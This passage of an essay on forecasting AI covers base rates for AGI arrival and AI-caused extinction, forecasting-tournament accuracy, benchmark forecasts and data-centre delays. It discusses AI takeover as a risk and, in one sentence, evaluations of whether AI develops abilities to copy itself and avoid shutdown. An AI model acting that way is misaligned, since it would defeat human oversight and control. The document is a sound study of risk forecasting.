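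The report's central estimate is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, about twice the 4 percent that comes from measuring attempts in calendar time. Davidson also ran the calculation with growth in total research effort as the measure of attempts, which gave 8 percent, and with growth in computing power, which gave 15 percent. Both were rising quickly, so the model counts many attempts in the years before 2036. Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30 percent and assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can't be built. A simple weighted average is 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15) = 8.1 percent. The full calculation also adjusts the weights for past failure and allows for a later starting date. Davidson chose the weights by intuition, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

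A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's report, objects that AGI research has no clear "first trial", so a probability for one is useless. Davidson's model is certainly unrealistic in this respect, but its dependence on *p* is a bigger problem. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of two of the original model's.

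Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, uses the result in *AI Timelines* to ask where the burden of proof lies. Davidson's central estimates rise to 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100, so early arrival should not be very surprising. Karnofsky puts the probability of "transformative AI", a similar milestone, at about 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, based on other evidence that includes a survey of AI researchers and estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, and expected readers to add it. Most of the case for arrival by 2060 therefore rests on details specific to AI, and if forecasters are making the planner's mistake about dates, they are making it in how they handle those details.

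### Base rates for extinction

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did something similar for the danger from AI. The estimated chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The estimates within single classes, which cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI, vary even more.

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
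|---|---|---|
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

The 67 percent is the share of genera of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff notes that other great apes are intelligent too and have caused no known extinctions. The figure falls to 17 percent when averaged over the four genera of great apes, and to 0.9 percent over the 72 genera of primates. One historical fact thus gives three very different base rates, which is the reference class problem again. The method of averaging matters even more. Across all the classes, an ordinary weighted average gives 3.75 percent, while a geometric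 mean, which is more sensitive to very small estimates, gives 0.03 percent.

For the inventions class, Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did. To get a probability from a record of zero, one has to start with an assumption about the risk. Freitas-Groff used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard choice for someone who knows very little. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and every harmless invention adds one to *b*. After *n* harmless inventions the estimated risk from the next is

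0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 + *n*) = 0.5/(*n* + 1).

The lowest figure in this class, 0.61 percent, corresponds to about 81 inventions. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), would give 1/(*n* + 2), or 1.2 percent, so switching between two standard ways to express ignorance roughly doubles the estimated risk. Counting distinct categories of invention instead of individual inventions leaves about nine cases and raises the estimate to 5 percent.

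Both priors also give the first threatening invention a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, which is the flaw Davidson found in the uniform prior for AGI. Davidson's rule can fix this. If the first invention had a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, the estimate after 81 harmless ones is 1/181, or 0.55 percent. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the estimate is almost unchanged, at about 0.01 percent. The record is evidence against a high risk, since 81 inventions would have only a 1 percent chance of all being harmless if each carried a risk of 5.5 percent. But it can't be used to tell one low risk from another. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because only a species that survived the inventions could count them.

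### Could any class serve as a floor?

For AI, the nearest equivalent of Sweden's transport floor is the class of other extinction threats. Freitas-Groff expects the average for this class to understate the danger because AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue goals. If that average is a minimum, the chance of extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI is at least 1 in 19,000. The overall risk would be this chance multiplied by the chance that anyone builds such a system.

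Not everyone would accept that minimum. Freitas-Groff notes that the class contains only threats whose scale scientists can estimate from evidence, so a more speculative danger might deserve a lower number. The other classes are less suitable as minimums. Freitas-Groff thinks the inventions estimate may be an upper bound, because it ignores humanity's long survival. He has no strong view on whether the species estimates are too high or too low. Estimates based on AI systems to date should understate the risk from more powerful ones, but they come from curves fitted to a handful of deaths, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. Davidson's prior does not provide a minimum probability of AGI arriving early either. Davidson thought its predictions for the first few years after 2020 were too high, because the AI systems of the time were far less capable than AGI.

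Even if everyone accepted the floor of 1 in 19,000, it would not settle the argument about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a 1 percent risk, taken at face value, would lead governments to consider measures as drastic as stopping AI development, but that risk is 190 times the floor.

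## How forecasts of AI progress and AI projects have turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress can already be scored, whereas nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it. Some of these AI forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) and 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate change and pandemics.

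### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall, and both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

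| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would probably miss all four, so the errors are not independent.

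The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than took place. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The results therefore give no general reason to trust experts over superforecasters.

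Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

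Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, collected the arguments that teams wrote about when advanced AI would arrive. These arguments all concern AGI, so they don't show that the superforecasters missed the benchmark scores or the Olympiad result because they relied too much on base rates. One team attributed its internal disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view", where the long view was that people had made overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Another argument for late dates came from the inside view, that larger versions of existing models would not be enough. One team quoted Davidson's calculated priors.

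### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The AI experts' smaller errors in forecasting benchmarks therefore only weakly support their higher estimate of extinction risk.

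Four months of discussion did not bring the two sides together either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the questions were too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern could also arise without confirmation bias, since someone may reasonably think that only much more capable systems would be dangerous.

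In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "skeptics", chosen because they disagreed. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, and the median skeptic gave 0.10 percent. After eight weeks the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Because the institute deliberately selected opposing groups, these figures don't measure the balance of expert opinion.

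The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, and both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from the many extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, which is one of the classes Freitas-Groff tried to quantify. Both sides therefore took an outside view, unlike Flyvbjerg's planners, who ignore precedent.

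The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

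### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey now run by the Forecasting Research Institute, have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so the score amounted to five correct answers.

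METR measures the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In spring 2026, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Panelists had raised their estimates of AI's impact since mid-2025, but the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century.

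People who expected fast progress were better at predicting benchmark scores, at least over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scored forecasts from 421 people in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half of them thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62 percent, against an actual score of 82) and too high on a coding one (88 percent, against 81).

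Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their one-year forecasts than the rest, so these results give no reason to favor short timelines.

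### A historical rate that failed

Base rates have failed most badly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. A forecaster who used the average for those 34 years would have expected less than half a problem in six months, and one who assumed the record pace would continue would have expected two. The actual number was at least 70 times the first forecast and 16 times the second.

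The old rate can't be defended by supposing that AI solves only one unusual kind of problem. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, often said to be AI's main strength, made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports almost the same share, 21 percent, for OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems. The model failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, but the results included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked highest.

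The rate failed because it measured how fast human mathematicians worked, and they were no longer the only ones solving problems. More years of data on them would have made the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Experts who could take AI into account also underestimated the pace of progress, though by less. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that the institute's panel gave a 20 percent chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or significantly help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 20 percent chance do happen, but this forecast missed in the same direction as the others.

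A forecaster could instead have looked at the record of AI systems themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its top score has risen fairly steadily. Extrapolating such a trend is also an outside view, because the forecaster uses earlier models as the past cases and needs no theory of how the next one will work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the top score at 161 in mid-2026 and its growth at 15 points a year, which implies about 166 by early November. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record of 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The extrapolation was too low by about half a year's growth, a far smaller error than the one in mathematics.

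However, an accurate forecast of the index would not have accurately predicted how many problems models solved. A model either proves a theorem or does not, so a small gain in ability can bring many problems of similar difficulty within reach at once. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have needed to know how hard the famous open problems were on the index's scale, and no model had yet solved enough of them to show that. Trends in AI's effects can also change abruptly. Many people who underestimated revenue in 2025 had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

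### Forecasts that ran too fast

Forecasters have also predicted progress much too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match forty years later. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

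These predictions are famous because they were badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts are too optimistic. Every prediction of human-level AI whose deadline has passed has also failed, but that would be true right up to the day before human-level AI arrived.

A more recent test is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median year for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026, the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

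The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would mean full automation of coding in 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70 to 90 percent, and a pace of 75 percent would put the milestone in mid-2027. The forecasters are assessing their own forecasts, and the result depends on which measures they include. They concede that they were wrong about public attention to AI and about China, which had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. Still, although progress was perhaps a quarter slower than the scenario described, the scenario was a better guide to benchmarks than most expert forecasts.

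Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that almost everyone it tracks who revised their AGI date in 2025 moved it later, while everyone who revised theirs between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These reversals suggest that forecasters give a lot of weight to the most recent few months.

Several bold forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives this about a 6 percent chance. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The accuracy of these forecasts will depend partly on the definitions used. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters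 gave a 21 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey soon afterwards, they gave a 13 percent chance by 2070 to a stricter version, in which cheap AI could fully replace human labor or AI had changed the world as profoundly as that would.

### Data centres

Building AI data centres is ordinary construction, with past projects to learn from. In 2025 the developer Related Digital announced a campus for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, at an estimated $7 billion. By April 2026 the figure had risen to $16 billion. Tolomia (2026) reports in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* that the developer did not answer questions about the difference.

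An increase of 129 percent would be well above the 73 percent average overrun for IT projects, but the two are not comparable. Flyvbjerg compares the finished cost with the estimate at the final decision to invest, whereas the $7 billion was an early announcement and the campus is unfinished. The $16 billion is also the amount of financing, which may cover more than the original estimate did. Rising prices could explain part of the gap. Tolomia cites a rise in the average cost of an American data centre from $534 to $960 per square foot in a year, which would raise the original estimate to $12.6 billion. But the average partly reflects a shift to more expensive buildings, and another index, for conventional data centres, rose by only 5.5 percent. Nothing in the public account indicates that the developer thought its project was unique.

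Delays seem common, although estimates of how common vary with the sample. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction. This part of the estimate is a simple use of the outside view, because data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build and only ten months of the year remained. In April the *Financial Times* used satellite analysis by the firm SynMax to identify likely delays at about 40 percent of American sites, some of more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the companies denied being behind schedule.

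In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) dispute a stronger claim from that spring, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. They blame news outlets for exaggerating an earlier Bloomberg article and recommend checking the filings for every project. Calculating a base rate would require a similarly complete list, including sites that opened on time, with the cost and opening date each developer gave when it committed to build. Without that list, the known cases show that announced figures can be badly wrong, but not how often or by how much on average.

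A site in Shackelford County, Texas, will be a small test of the two views. Vantage Data Centers is building it for Oracle, which will supply the computing power to OpenAI. Vantage promised the first building for the second half of 2026. From satellite images taken in early April, SynMax estimated that the building would be ready in December at the earliest. Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* reports that it could take until the end of 2027 if work went at the typical pace of similar projects.
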